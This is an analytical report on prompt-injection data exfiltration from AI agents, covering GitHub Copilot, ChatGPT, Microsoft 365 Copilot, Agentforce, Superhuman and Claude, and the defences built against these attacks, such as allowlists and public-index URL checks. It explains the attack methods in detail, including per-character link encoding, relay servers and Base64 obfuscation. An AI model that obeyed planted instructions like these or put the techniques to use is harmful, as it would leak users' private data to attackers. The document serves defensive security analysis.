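GitHub still had to display outside images, because many projects use them in their documentation. It does this through a proxy server called Camo. When a developer saves a page containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on Camo's site that includes a signature, which GitHub calculates from the original address and a secret key. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature, fetches the image from the outside server and returns it. The browser contacts only GitHub, so the request complies with the policy.

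This arrangement blocks the simple leak. If Copilot put a password into the original address, the signature would no longer match, and Copilot could not calculate a new one without the key.

Mayraz therefore collected valid signatures in advance. He prepared a separate image address on his own server for each letter and symbol, and had GitHub sign them all. GitHub signs the outside image addresses in any text that a user submits, so he didn't need to break into anything. His hidden comment contained the signed links and described the task to Copilot as a game of drawing text with images. Copilot picked the images that matched the private text, and the user's browser loaded them in order. Camo fetched each one from Mayraz's server, and he could read the text from the server's log. The user saw nothing unusual, since every image was a single transparent pixel.

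Mayraz had Copilot add a new random number to the end of each link so that the browser would not reuse a stored image when a letter was repeated. Camo accepted the longer links, so its signature evidently did not cover that part of the address. With repeats and order both preserved, each link can carry up to 6.6 bits, because it is chosen from 95 links, one for each printable character.

In one demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. In another, it searched the victim's code for "AWS_KEY", a label that suggests a key to Amazon's cloud service, and leaked what it found. Stealing a whole codebase at one image per character would be very slow, but the attacker could have Copilot search for the valuable part and leak only that.

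According to Legit Security, GitHub fixed the problem by turning off images in Copilot Chat completely, and the fix was in place by 14 August 2025. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub told Mayraz that day that it had stopped people from using Camo to leak sensitive information. Turning off images is somewhat inconvenient for users, but GitHub does not have to work out which signed links are suspicious.

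### What the signature proved

Camo's signature shows that GitHub issued a link and that nobody has since changed the signed part, so a model can't write data into the address. In CamoLeak, however, Copilot encoded the data through its choice of links, and every link it could choose had a valid signature.

GitHub could have inspected each of Mayraz's images by hand and found only a harmless pixel. Checking the signatures one at a time doesn't show their order either, so the links for "c", "a" and "t" pass in any order. The host country in Simmons's work on monitoring a nuclear test ban had the same problem, since it could read every message and still miss the hidden bit.

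The attack also showed that GitHub's signatures did not tie links to the pages they were issued for. Mayraz obtained his links by submitting ordinary text, and they worked in another user's private chat. A stricter scheme that made links signed for a project's documentation fail in the chat would have stopped this version of the attack, but an attacker who found a way to get links signed for the chat could still have used the same method.

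### Bing's tracking links

ChatGPT's url_safe check, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, had a similar weakness. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) lists some factors that appeared to affect the check's result: whether the site was trusted, any subdomain and parameters in the address, and what had already appeared in the conversation. But the check accepted every address at bing.com.

Bing's search results use tracking links at bing.com that redirect visitors to the listed sites. Any site in Bing's index, including one set up by an attacker, therefore has a bing.com address that leads to it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* describes this as "an open redirect as a service". The check approved the bing.com address, and Bing then redirected the browser to a site that the check might have refused.

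Nobody outside Bing can alter a tracking link without breaking it, so ChatGPT could not add a user's data to one. Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To leak "Hello", ChatGPT would display the links for H, E, L, L and O in that order. As with Camo, the trusted company's links resisted tampering, so the attacker could only choose among existing ones.

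The researchers also had to get around the separation between web pages and private data. They concluded that ChatGPT used a separate model to read pages, which identified itself as SearchGPT and had no access to the user's memories or conversation. A malicious page could therefore not get private data from SearchGPT directly, but SearchGPT's summary went back into the conversation. Tenable's page made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions, which ChatGPT followed when the user sent the next message. A fault in how ChatGPT's website displayed code hid these instructions from the user. The researchers could also get the instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory, so that the leak continued in later conversations.

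Separating the two models kept private data away from the hostile page, but text from the page still reached the model that held the data.

Tenable reported the Bing weakness to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. It had asked for updates six times by early March 2025, and then published its advisory with no fix available. In November 2025, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its seven findings, but that several still applied to the newer GPT-5. One of its GPT-5 demonstrations combined a blog comment, the hidden instructions and the url_safe bypass to leak private data through images.

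### EchoLeak: a trusted server that fetches other addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Labs attacked Copilot with a single email. Copilot retrieved the email when the victim asked a question on a related subject, even if the victim hadn't opened it. The researchers made this more likely by covering many subjects in one long message. They worded the email's instructions as if for a human recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection didn't catch them.

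Microsoft had two further filters on Copilot's output. One removed Markdown links and images that pointed outside the company. Markdown usually puts the address directly after the link's text, but it also has a reference format that works like a footnote. The text has a label, and the address appears elsewhere next to the same label. Microsoft's filter missed this format, but the software that displayed Copilot's answers still turned it into a working link or image.

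The other filter was a content security policy for images. Ravia's copy of the policy has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site. The researchers could not use redirects, because the browser would not follow one from an approved image address to their server. They needed an approved site whose own server would fetch an address on request.

They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A similar function in Microsoft Teams required no invitation. The victim's browser requested an image from Teams, and the Teams server then requested an address at the attacker's site. A content security policy applies only to requests from the browser, so it could not block this second request.

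This relay did the same job as Camo but did not limit Copilot to signed links. Copilot could write private data directly into the address for Teams to fetch, instead of spelling it out one character at a time. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including retrieved files and the whole chat history.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory for it, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had not affected any customers.

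The image policy that Ravia published also allowed bing.com. A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security company Varonis, described another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot that used this site as the relay. Bing's image search can fetch a picture from an address that a user supplies, and the researchers had it fetch one from an address containing the title of a private email. Some email titles include login codes, so a title can be enough to break into an account. The victim had to click a link that opened Copilot with the instructions already entered.

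Another Microsoft defence against unwanted images turned Copilot's formatting into plain text. But it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, and the browser had requested the image while Copilot was still writing. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Varonis advises companies to check their allowlists for sites that fetch addresses supplied by users.

### ForcedLeak: a trusted name with a new owner

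Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies run AI agents on those records. Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in an online form that prospective customers use to send a company their details. When an employee later asked the agent about the new entry, the agent put other customers' email addresses into an image URL.

Salesforce's content security policy allowed images from my-salesforce-cms.com, but that domain's registration had expired. The researchers bought it for $5, according to the security news service BeyondMachines. They then owned a trusted site and could read its log, so they needed neither a relay nor a link for each character.

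The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it. A browser only checks whether the domain name in a request matches one in the policy, so it doesn't detect that a domain has been sold. A company can therefore introduce this weakness without changing any software, by failing to renew a domain registration.

Salesforce learned of the problem on 28 July 2025 and introduced new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. It had to regain control of the expired domain name and correct its policy. It also began to enforce an allowlist on the links that agents produce, in addition to the browser's rule about images. Salesforce said the new control would prevent agents from calling or generating malicious links (The Hacker News, 2025). This second allowlist, like the first, depends on Salesforce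 keeping track of who owns each site.

### Superhuman: a trusted site that stores what strangers send

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on the email program Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google also hosts its online forms. The creator of a form can make links with the answers already filled in, and opening such a link can submit the answers immediately. A malicious email contained instructions for Superhuman's assistant to put the contents of other emails into one of these links and display it as an image. The browser received no picture, but its request for one submitted the emails' contents to the attacker's form.

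Willison identified two root causes of the problem. A rule allowed Google Forms, and that site stores an answer even when it arrives in a GET request. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in one response and parts of more than 40 emails in another test.

PromptArmor reported the leak on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features on Monday and began releasing fixes the next day. PromptArmor published the details on 12 January 2026. That April, it found that OpenAI's Codex, an agent for programming and office work, could also leak emails through an image that submitted a Google form. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* says OpenAI has since fixed this. The Google Forms route had been public for three months by then, but each company had to find and close it in its own product.

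Cloud storage caused the same problem for ChatGPT. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* names windows.net as one of the sites that url_safe trusted. Microsoft's cloud customers can rent storage at windows.net addresses and inspect the log of requests to it. In August 2025, the security research group Zenity Labs used the same kind of storage after url_safe refused the group's first choice, an address at a service for inspecting web requests.

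Google made a more obvious mistake with Antigravity, its tool for writing code with AI agents. By default, Antigravity's browser could open only listed sites, but Willison noted in November 2025 that the list included webhook.site. That site exists to record incoming requests and show them to whoever set up the address.

### Claude Cowork: uploads to another customer's account

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can contact only approved sites. One of these was Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork needed it to work. The API also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

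PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, describes an attack that used this function. A user gave Cowork a document with hidden instructions, which included the attacker's API key, a code that identifies a customer's account. Claude used the key to upload a confidential loan document to the attacker's account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and a different version also worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.

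Johann Rehberger had found the same route in October 2025, in the tool that Claude used to run code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that the tool's default allowlist was short and mainly covered services for downloading software, but its first entry was Anthropic's API. An attacker could steal up to 30 megabytes in one upload. Leaking that much through 36 fixed links would take at least 46 million requests. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as outside its reporting programme's scope, and said five days later that this had been an error.

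Rehberger suggested letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar fix that Anthropic made later. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to the API and passes on only those that carry the token issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is the same. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, since that would create another relay. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

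The original rule checked only which site a request was going to. The new one also checks whose account will receive the data.

### What makes an allowlist hold

All these filters matched the site's name correctly, but a trusted name does not show what will happen to a request once it arrives. The site may redirect the visitor, fetch another address, store text for a stranger to read, or have a new owner. Anthropic previously thought of the list of trusted sites as a set of safe destinations. It now recommends thinking of each entry as permission to use every function on that site.

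By that standard, many common entries are risky. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of npm, where programmers download JavaScript packages. Anyone with a free account can also publish a package there, so a manipulated agent could publish private data in one. GitHub has the same problem, because an agent can upload data to a public project. Entries that cover all of a cloud company's subdomains are also risky, because an attacker can become a customer and get a matching address.

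PromptArmor advises companies to approve the exact address they need. Before adding a site, they should check whether an outsider could receive data there by registering an address, supplying an API key or setting up a form. This check would have exposed the problems with Google Forms and Anthropic's API. Companies also need to repeat it, because a site's ownership and functions can change.

Even a flawed allowlist forces an attacker to find a suitable trusted site, but without an allowlist the attacker can send data straight to their own server. PromptArmor found that this worked in other parts of Superhuman's products. Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads web pages, would load an image from the attacker's server, with financial data in the image's address. The web search tool in Superhuman's email program could open any address.

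Limits on outgoing traffic also help when a malicious instruction looks legitimate. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's checks for prompt injection had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outside server or the agent's access to the password file.

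An allowlist can also defeat per-character links, which a rule against altering addresses cannot do, because the attacker has to find out which links the agent opened. If every approved site keeps its logs private and gives outsiders no way to receive data, the attacker learns nothing, whatever order the agent opens links in. Even a public count of visits to each page could leak data. Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat came close to meeting these conditions, since it allowed only a few hosts that all belonged to Microsoft, but the much longer list for Microsoft 365 Copilot included several services that would fetch outside addresses.

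How practical such a short list is depends on what the agent does. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which supports OpenAI's concern about frequent warnings. After Anthropic confined Claude Code to a workspace with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do most tasks without asking. A programming agent can do much of its work under those conditions, but an agent that answers questions from the open web has to visit sites that nobody has reviewed in advance.

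## September 2025 to January 2026: ChatGPT is stopped from building links and leaks by choosing them

ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is an agent that spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents on a subject and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their email. In June 2025 Radware showed that a single email could make it send an employee's name and address to an outside server. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. Radware then got data out through web addresses that ChatGPT did not change.

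### ShadowLeak: an employee's details in one address

*ShadowLeak*, Radware's technical report on the first attack, describes an email that looked like a routine message about a restructuring but also contained instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. An attacker could hide these instructions in white or tiny text. They told the assistant to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and look the person up in what appeared to be a staff directory. The directory's web address led to the attacker's server.

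The attack began when the user asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. Deep Research read the genuine personnel email and the planted one. It then added the employee's details to the attacker's web address and opened it, without asking the user or showing anything on screen.

The researchers needed several attempts because OpenAI already had some safeguards. Deep Research refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside site. When the researchers made the task sound legitimate, it still treated the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. Later versions of the email got Deep Research to open the address, but it sometimes left out the personal data.

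The attack became reliable when the researchers had the model convert the details into Base64, a standard way to write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They think this worked because the software that opened the address received only a harmless-looking string. A filter that searches for recognisable secrets can miss secrets that the model encodes first.

Radware's researchers got plenty of feedback, because they could ask ChatGPT about its tools and read parts of its reasoning, which it displayed at the time. Any attacker with access to Deep Research could have done the same, although David C had suggested that limited feedback would hold attackers back.

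### Why the victim's company saw nothing

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory published on 18 September, explains why a company would struggle to detect the leak. Its firewall and data loss prevention software inspect traffic leaving its network. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers read the emails and sent the request to the attacker, so the stolen data never crossed that network. An allowlist on the company's connection would not have stopped the leak. In the earlier image leaks, the request came from the user's browser, where the company had a chance to block it.

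The company could still remove hidden text from emails before an agent reads them. Radware recommends doing this but expects it to have limited effect. Radware prefers software that checks whether an agent's actions match what the user asked for, and was inviting customers to test its own product for protecting agents.

Radware also wrote that it had found no limits on where Deep Research could send requests that were comparable to url_safe's limits on images. However, a request that failed once could succeed on another try, which suggests that OpenAI did have some check on suspicious addresses but applied it inconsistently.

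Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### The ban on building links

According to Radware, after the fix ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as provided, and refused to add parameters even when explicitly told to. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* also presents this restriction as OpenAI's response to ShadowLeak. Radware described ChatGPT's behaviour from outside, and did not say whether OpenAI had trained the model to refuse or added software that compared each address with the original.

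The ban greatly reduced how much data one request could carry. The sample record in the ShadowLeak report, a name and a street address in Tel Aviv, is 40 characters long and fits into one URL. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so an 8,000-byte URL has room for almost 6,000 bytes of stolen text. If ChatGPT cannot change the URL, the attacker can learn only from which URL it opens.

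But ChatGPT would still open an unaltered link no matter who had provided it, even a stranger who had sent it by email. The stranger could include as many links as would fit in the email.

### ZombieAgent: one prepared link per character

On 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing the ShadowLeak advisory, Radware reported a way around the ban. Zvika Babo, who had also worked on ShadowLeak, discovered it. The attacker again sends an email with instructions, but this time includes a list of complete web addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space.

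The attack starts when the user asks ChatGPT to do anything involving Gmail. ChatGPT reads the inbox, comes across the email and follows its instructions. It finds the data the attacker wants, changes capitals to lower case and replaces each space with a symbol, so that every letter, digit and space has a matching link. It then opens the links one at a time, in the order of the characters. Radware's example, the name "Zvika Doe", takes nine requests. The attacker reads the name from the server's log.

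Radware states that ChatGPT "never constructs URLs" in this attack, and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* likewise reports that the agent did not modify the links. Someone reading the log might think ChatGPT had added one letter at a time to a shared address, because each of Radware's addresses ended in the character it stood for. If ChatGPT had been adding letters, OpenAI could have stopped the attack by enforcing its ban more strictly, but ChatGPT leaked the data while fully obeying the ban.

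In an advisory published on 8 January 2026, Radware attributed the bypass to "a character-by-character exfiltration technique and indirect link manipulation". The advisory did not define "indirect link manipulation" or explain how it differed from the character-by-character technique. The word "manipulation" is slightly misleading, because the links stay the same and the attacker influences only which ones the agent opens.

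Rehberger had tried the same idea on ChatGPT's images in 2023, and CamoLeak had used it against GitHub earlier in 2025. url_safe had rejected most of Rehberger's addresses even though nobody had changed them. The ban, however, applied only to changes that ChatGPT made to an address, and Radware mentions no rejected links.

Simplifying the text loses some information, including capitals. This hardly matters for a name, but passwords are usually case-sensitive. If a stolen password contains eight letters, the attacker has 256 combinations of capitals and small letters to try. An attacker could avoid this by preparing more links, as Mayraz did for CamoLeak.

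### Why the links carried position numbers

Babo also prepared a separate set of links for each position in the text, as Schwartzman had done for postal codes in 2024. Each request therefore revealed both a character and its position.

Radware gives order as the reason for this change, but it also allows for repeated characters, which the example "Zvika Doe" does not contain.

The attacker has to prepare many more links. A block of b characters needs 26 × b links for letters and 10 × b for digits, or 36 × b in total. The list also becomes long, because each of Radware's addresses has about 50 characters:

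| Characters in the block | Links needed | Approximate length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1,800 characters |
| 10 | 360 | 18,000 characters |
| 40 | 1,440 | 72,000 characters |
| 1,000 | 36,000 | 1.8 million characters |

Radware's formula leaves out the space symbol, which adds one link per position. Radware's example has ten positions, so it needs 360 links, or 370 with spaces.

The list of links grows so quickly that the method is practical for names, codes and short records, but not for whole documents. ZombieAgent would need about 40 requests and well over a thousand links to send the 40-character record that ShadowLeak could send in one request.

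### What "100% success" means

Radware sent an improved version of ZombieAgent on 29 September and recorded a "100% success rate". BugCrowd, which receives security reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack the next day. This is good evidence that ZombieAgent worked, but not of how often it worked, because Radware does not say how many times it ran the attack or whether a run counted as a success only if every character arrived correctly.

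The number of runs greatly affects how well a test measures an attack's reliability. An attack that works 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all of five runs. An attack that works 74% of the time has about the same chance of succeeding in all of ten. The definition of success matters too, because ZombieAgent requires ChatGPT to make a long series of correct choices. If ChatGPT picks the right link 99% of the time, a nine-character name arrives intact in 91% of runs, but a 40-character record in only 67%.

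Reported success rates for ShadowLeak vary. Radware's advisory says a simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time, while the technical report gives 100% for the final version. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints much of the more elaborate email and says it worked 50% of the time in testing, with the same user request that Radware used. Neither company gives the number of runs. OpenAI may have tested a different version of the model or the email, but it does not say.

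Even the lower figure is serious for a defender, because an attacker can send more than one email, to more than one person. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%.

### Memory and spreading

The basic attack leaks data once. Radware also used ChatGPT's memory to make it keep leaking data, as Rehberger had done in 2024. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connector, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail. OpenAI had also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's links from memory.

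ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector, because the first restriction blocked only the reverse order. Radware put instructions in a file, and when the user shared it, ChatGPT saved two rules to its memory. Under the first, it would read a particular email from the attacker before answering each message and do what the email said. Under the second, it would save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The links were in the email, so the restriction on opening links from memory did not apply.

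This increases the total leak without adding data to any single request. If ChatGPT sends ten characters before each answer, the attacker has 1,000 characters after 100 messages. The user only has to share the file once.

In another version, ChatGPT leaks email addresses from the user's inbox, adding a symbol to mark where each one ends. The attacker's server then automatically sends the same malicious email to those people. This is the account in the technical report, while Radware's January advisory describes the agent itself sending the new messages. If the server sends them, stopping the leak of addresses would keep the attack from spreading, but taking away ChatGPT's ability to send email would not.

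### Whether anyone used the attacks

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks reports of harm from AI. Its *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that thefts had already occurred when OpenAI fixed the flaw, and classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard. The entry, which is labelled as AI-generated, names no victim and gives no date or other details of a theft. Radware's demonstrations may have been mistaken for real attacks.

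Radware's own publicity could have added to the confusion. In the press release, Radware (2026) quotes one of its vice presidents, Pascal Geenens, as saying that companies cannot see what agents do and that attackers are "already exploiting" this blind spot. He did not mention a theft through ZombieAgent. The legal notice below the press release lists his statement as an example of a forward-looking statement, which may not turn out to be true.

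A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak in real attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. None of these accounts documents a theft by either method, but that is only weak evidence that nobody tried, since a victim's company would have had no record of the request. OpenAI can check this more easily because the requests came from its servers.

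### The new rule for links in email

BugCrowd forwarded the ZombieAgent report to OpenAI on 30 September and contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware asked about progress. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. It had taken about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak. Radware published the attack on 8 January 2026. By then, more people could connect ChatGPT to their email and files, because OpenAI had made connectors generally available in December and renamed them "apps", according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. TechRadar also noted that Radware had not explained how the fix worked.

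Later that month, OpenAI described its general rule for opening links, without mentioning ZombieAgent. Agents may automatically open only addresses that OpenAI's web crawler has already found on the public web. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying this check to the pages that Deep Research opens. Radware had found no comparable limit there the year before.

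Under this rule, ChatGPT does not accept a link just because it found the link in an email. An attacker who invents a set of links and puts them only in an email can therefore no longer count on ChatGPT to open them unnoticed. OpenAI had already applied some of this caution to links in ChatGPT's memory. As far as Rehberger could tell in his post for Embrace The Red, ChatGPT treats a link that the user types into the chat as safe for that conversation.

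## January 2026: OpenAI checks each address against a public web index

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI explained how ChatGPT and its agents decide which web addresses to open without asking the user. An agent may open an address automatically if OpenAI's web crawler, a program that explores public pages, has already found that exact address. This makes it very hard for an agent to write private data into an address unnoticed. An agent can still leak data through its choice of which public addresses to open.

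Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell wrote the announcement, which OpenAI published with a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. In his post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger welcomed this openness, since outsiders had learned url_safe's rules mainly by testing it. He noted that OpenAI checks addresses against its own index, not Bing's as he had once guessed.

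OpenAI was already using a similar rule before the announcement. A news article from that month, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, reports that the December fix for ZombieAgent stopped ChatGPT from opening a link in an email unless the link appeared in a public index or came directly from the user.

### Two links through the check

The crawler builds its index by scanning public pages, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a page or loads an image, software looks for the complete address in the index. If the address is missing, the software either has the agent try a different site or shows the user a warning, and the user decides whether to open the link.

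Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a flood, and a search finds an article at `example.com/news/flood`. The crawler recorded that address after the newspaper published the article, so ChatGPT opens it without interrupting the user. The newspaper's server receives the same address from every reader.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page for ChatGPT to add the user's email address to a link on the attacker's site. The crawler may have recorded the original link, since the site is public, but not the longer version, because nobody has published a link containing this user's email address. ChatGPT therefore doesn't open the longer link automatically. Unless the user approves it, the attacker's server receives no request.

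This check works only if the crawler stays separate from users' chats. If it collected addresses from chats, an address containing someone's secret could enter the index and later pass the check. In 2024, url_safe had a related fault, because it accepted any address already in the conversation, including those in an attacker's instructions.

The exception for links in the user's own messages is useful because people often share links that no crawler has seen, such as links to private documents. It also creates some risk because users sometimes paste in text that a stranger wrote.

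### What OpenAI guarantees

OpenAI describes the aim as "preventing the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. As "quietly" implies, data can still leak if the user approves a request after a warning. The guarantee also covers only the address, so it does not apply to a file that an agent uploads, for example. OpenAI adds that a page whose address passes the check may still contain false information, harmful instructions or attempts to deceive the user.

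The guarantee is probabilistic. OpenAI reasons that an address that became public independently of a user's conversation is much less likely to contain that user's private data. Suppose a secret has M equally likely values, and the index contains the matching addresses for m of them. Because the crawler builds the index independently of the secret, the chance that the agent's address is in it is m/M.

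A random twelve-character password has about 4.8 × 10²³ possible values. Even if the index contained a billion addresses, each containing a different password, the chance that one of them matched would be about one in 476 trillion.

An exact-match check blocks encoded data, as in ShadowLeak, without detecting the data itself, because the encoded version also produces an address that nobody has published. The same applies to data in a filename or a new subdomain. The check also blocks the shortened addresses that Imperva and Schwartzman used, unless the crawler has found each one separately.

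Redirects are less of a problem for this check than for a list of trusted sites. A public redirect address is the same for everyone, and if an agent adds data to it, the resulting address is not in the index.

Private addresses sometimes become public. Some services that scan links for malware publish the addresses people submit, which can include password-reset links. If the crawler found one of these, an agent could open it automatically, but the secret in the address would already be exposed.

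The guarantee is much weaker for facts with few possible values. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car-search address ending in "London", which ChatGPT might offer to a user who lives there. If the site has a public page for every large city, then m equals M, so every address passes the check and the one the agent opens reveals where the user lives.

### What a choice among public addresses reveals

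An attacker can exploit the same gap deliberately. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI points out in its paper that the method Rehberger described in 2023, which uses a separate address for each letter, can still work if all the addresses are in the index. The index shows that an address existed before the conversation, but not why the agent chose it, so each choice among N public addresses can still carry up to log₂ N bits.

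Strictly speaking, this does not break OpenAI's guarantee, because none of the addresses contains the user's data. But in March 2026, OpenAI described the check more broadly, calling it Safe Url and saying it was designed to detect when information from a conversation would be sent to a third party. An index can detect this only indirectly, by flagging unfamiliar addresses. Many of these contain nothing private, and the check misses information that an agent conveys by choosing among familiar addresses.

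The check still makes such attacks harder than ZombieAgent was. The crawler must find every link first, so an attacker needs more preparation and leaves traces in an index that OpenAI can search. Rehberger called the change a significant improvement and concluded that attacks had become more complex, but that the problem was not solved.

OpenAI presents the check as one of several layers of protection, along with training, monitoring and attacks by its own testers. In March it wrote that most of the attempts it knew of to steal information from a conversation failed because ChatGPT's training made it refuse. Safe Url is for cases where an attacker persuades the model. OpenAI compares this to how an employer treats a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it limits how much the worker can give away.

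The check does not limit leaks through public addresses in this way, though. If the model's training fails to prevent such a leak, OpenAI has to notice it some other way. OpenAI is well placed to do so when the requests come from its own servers, because a series of pages unrelated to the user's question would look odd. A single request that reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary browsing.

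*The Framing Gap* (2026) provides some evidence that ChatGPT's protections work well in combination. Its researchers planted instructions to leak a secret, and these instructions succeeded in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used a model through an API. In ChatGPT itself, none of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret. If the trials were independent, a true success rate above about 6% would be unlikely to produce that result. But the researchers could not see inside the product, so they did not attribute the result to Safe Url or any other particular defence.

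### Rehberger's two proposals

Rehberger suggested two ways to reduce the remaining leak. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page it fetches, perhaps for only a few minutes, and use the copy if it needs the page again. Or OpenAI could prevent an agent from visiting the same full address more than once in a session. In both cases the site would receive only one request for each address, at least for a while, so an agent with one link per letter could not spell a word with a repeated letter.

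Neither change would greatly reduce the theoretical maximum, but an attacker would need more links, such as ZombieAgent's separate set for each position. Babo could prepare these with little effort when ChatGPT accepted any unaltered link. Preparing them is harder if the crawler must already have found every one.

ChatGPT may already do some of this, since it would not open the same address twice when Schwartzman tested it in 2024. Rehberger said in 2026 that he had not recently tested for such limits.

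A ban on repeat visits is practical for at least some agents. *PatchScout* (2026) describes a research agent that collects public web pages and never revisits an address during a run, to reduce the load on websites. The ban would be more awkward for an agent that operates a browser, since people often return to a page or reload it to check for changes. Keeping copies of visited pages is less disruptive because the agent can reread them, though it may miss updates.

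The PatchScout paper also argues that malicious text could not make its agent do anything beyond retrieving pages. This is reassuring for an agent that never logs in and works only with public pages, but an agent with access to someone's email can leak data just by retrieving pages.

Rehberger acknowledged that his proposals would still allow limited leaks. The first visit to each page would reach the site, and one visit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact. A visit leaks nothing to the site if the agent reads a copy that OpenAI stored before the conversation began. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced an optional setting that restricts browsing to stored copies.

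Limiting the number of pages an agent can read, as Rehberger suggested for images in 2023, would reduce the leak more than banning repeats. However, a strict limit would suit Deep Research less than an agent that answers short questions, because Deep Research may need to read many pages for one report.

### Blocked pages and warnings

The check can't distinguish an address that contains a secret from a harmless one that the crawler has missed. The crawler may not have reached an article published a few minutes ago, or the results of a search with an unusual combination of filters. When an address isn't in the index, the agent has to find another source or interrupt the user.

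For privacy or commercial reasons, some websites ask OpenAI not to index them. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to these sites. This makes them less convenient to visit through ChatGPT.

Developers who build apps inside ChatGPT have also complained about the warnings. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that users saw a warning whenever they clicked a link to the developer's own website. Apps from larger companies, including Uber, did not seem to have this problem. The reply advised the developer to declare the sites the app links to and submit a new version. This removes an unnecessary warning, but ChatGPT then goes back to trusting a whole site for those links.

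Uneven warnings can also look like bias. OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) reports that in March ChatGPT warned users about links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, but not about links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. An index could produce such a difference without political intent if its crawler had recorded one site's pages but missed the other's.

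If the index is missing too many addresses, users may learn to click through the warnings. OpenAI raised the same objection to strict lists of trusted sites.

The warning shows users the link's address, says that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and lets them copy or open it. A careful user would notice their email address in the link, but few would recognise it in Base64, so encoding can still help an attacker when the user decides whether to open the link.

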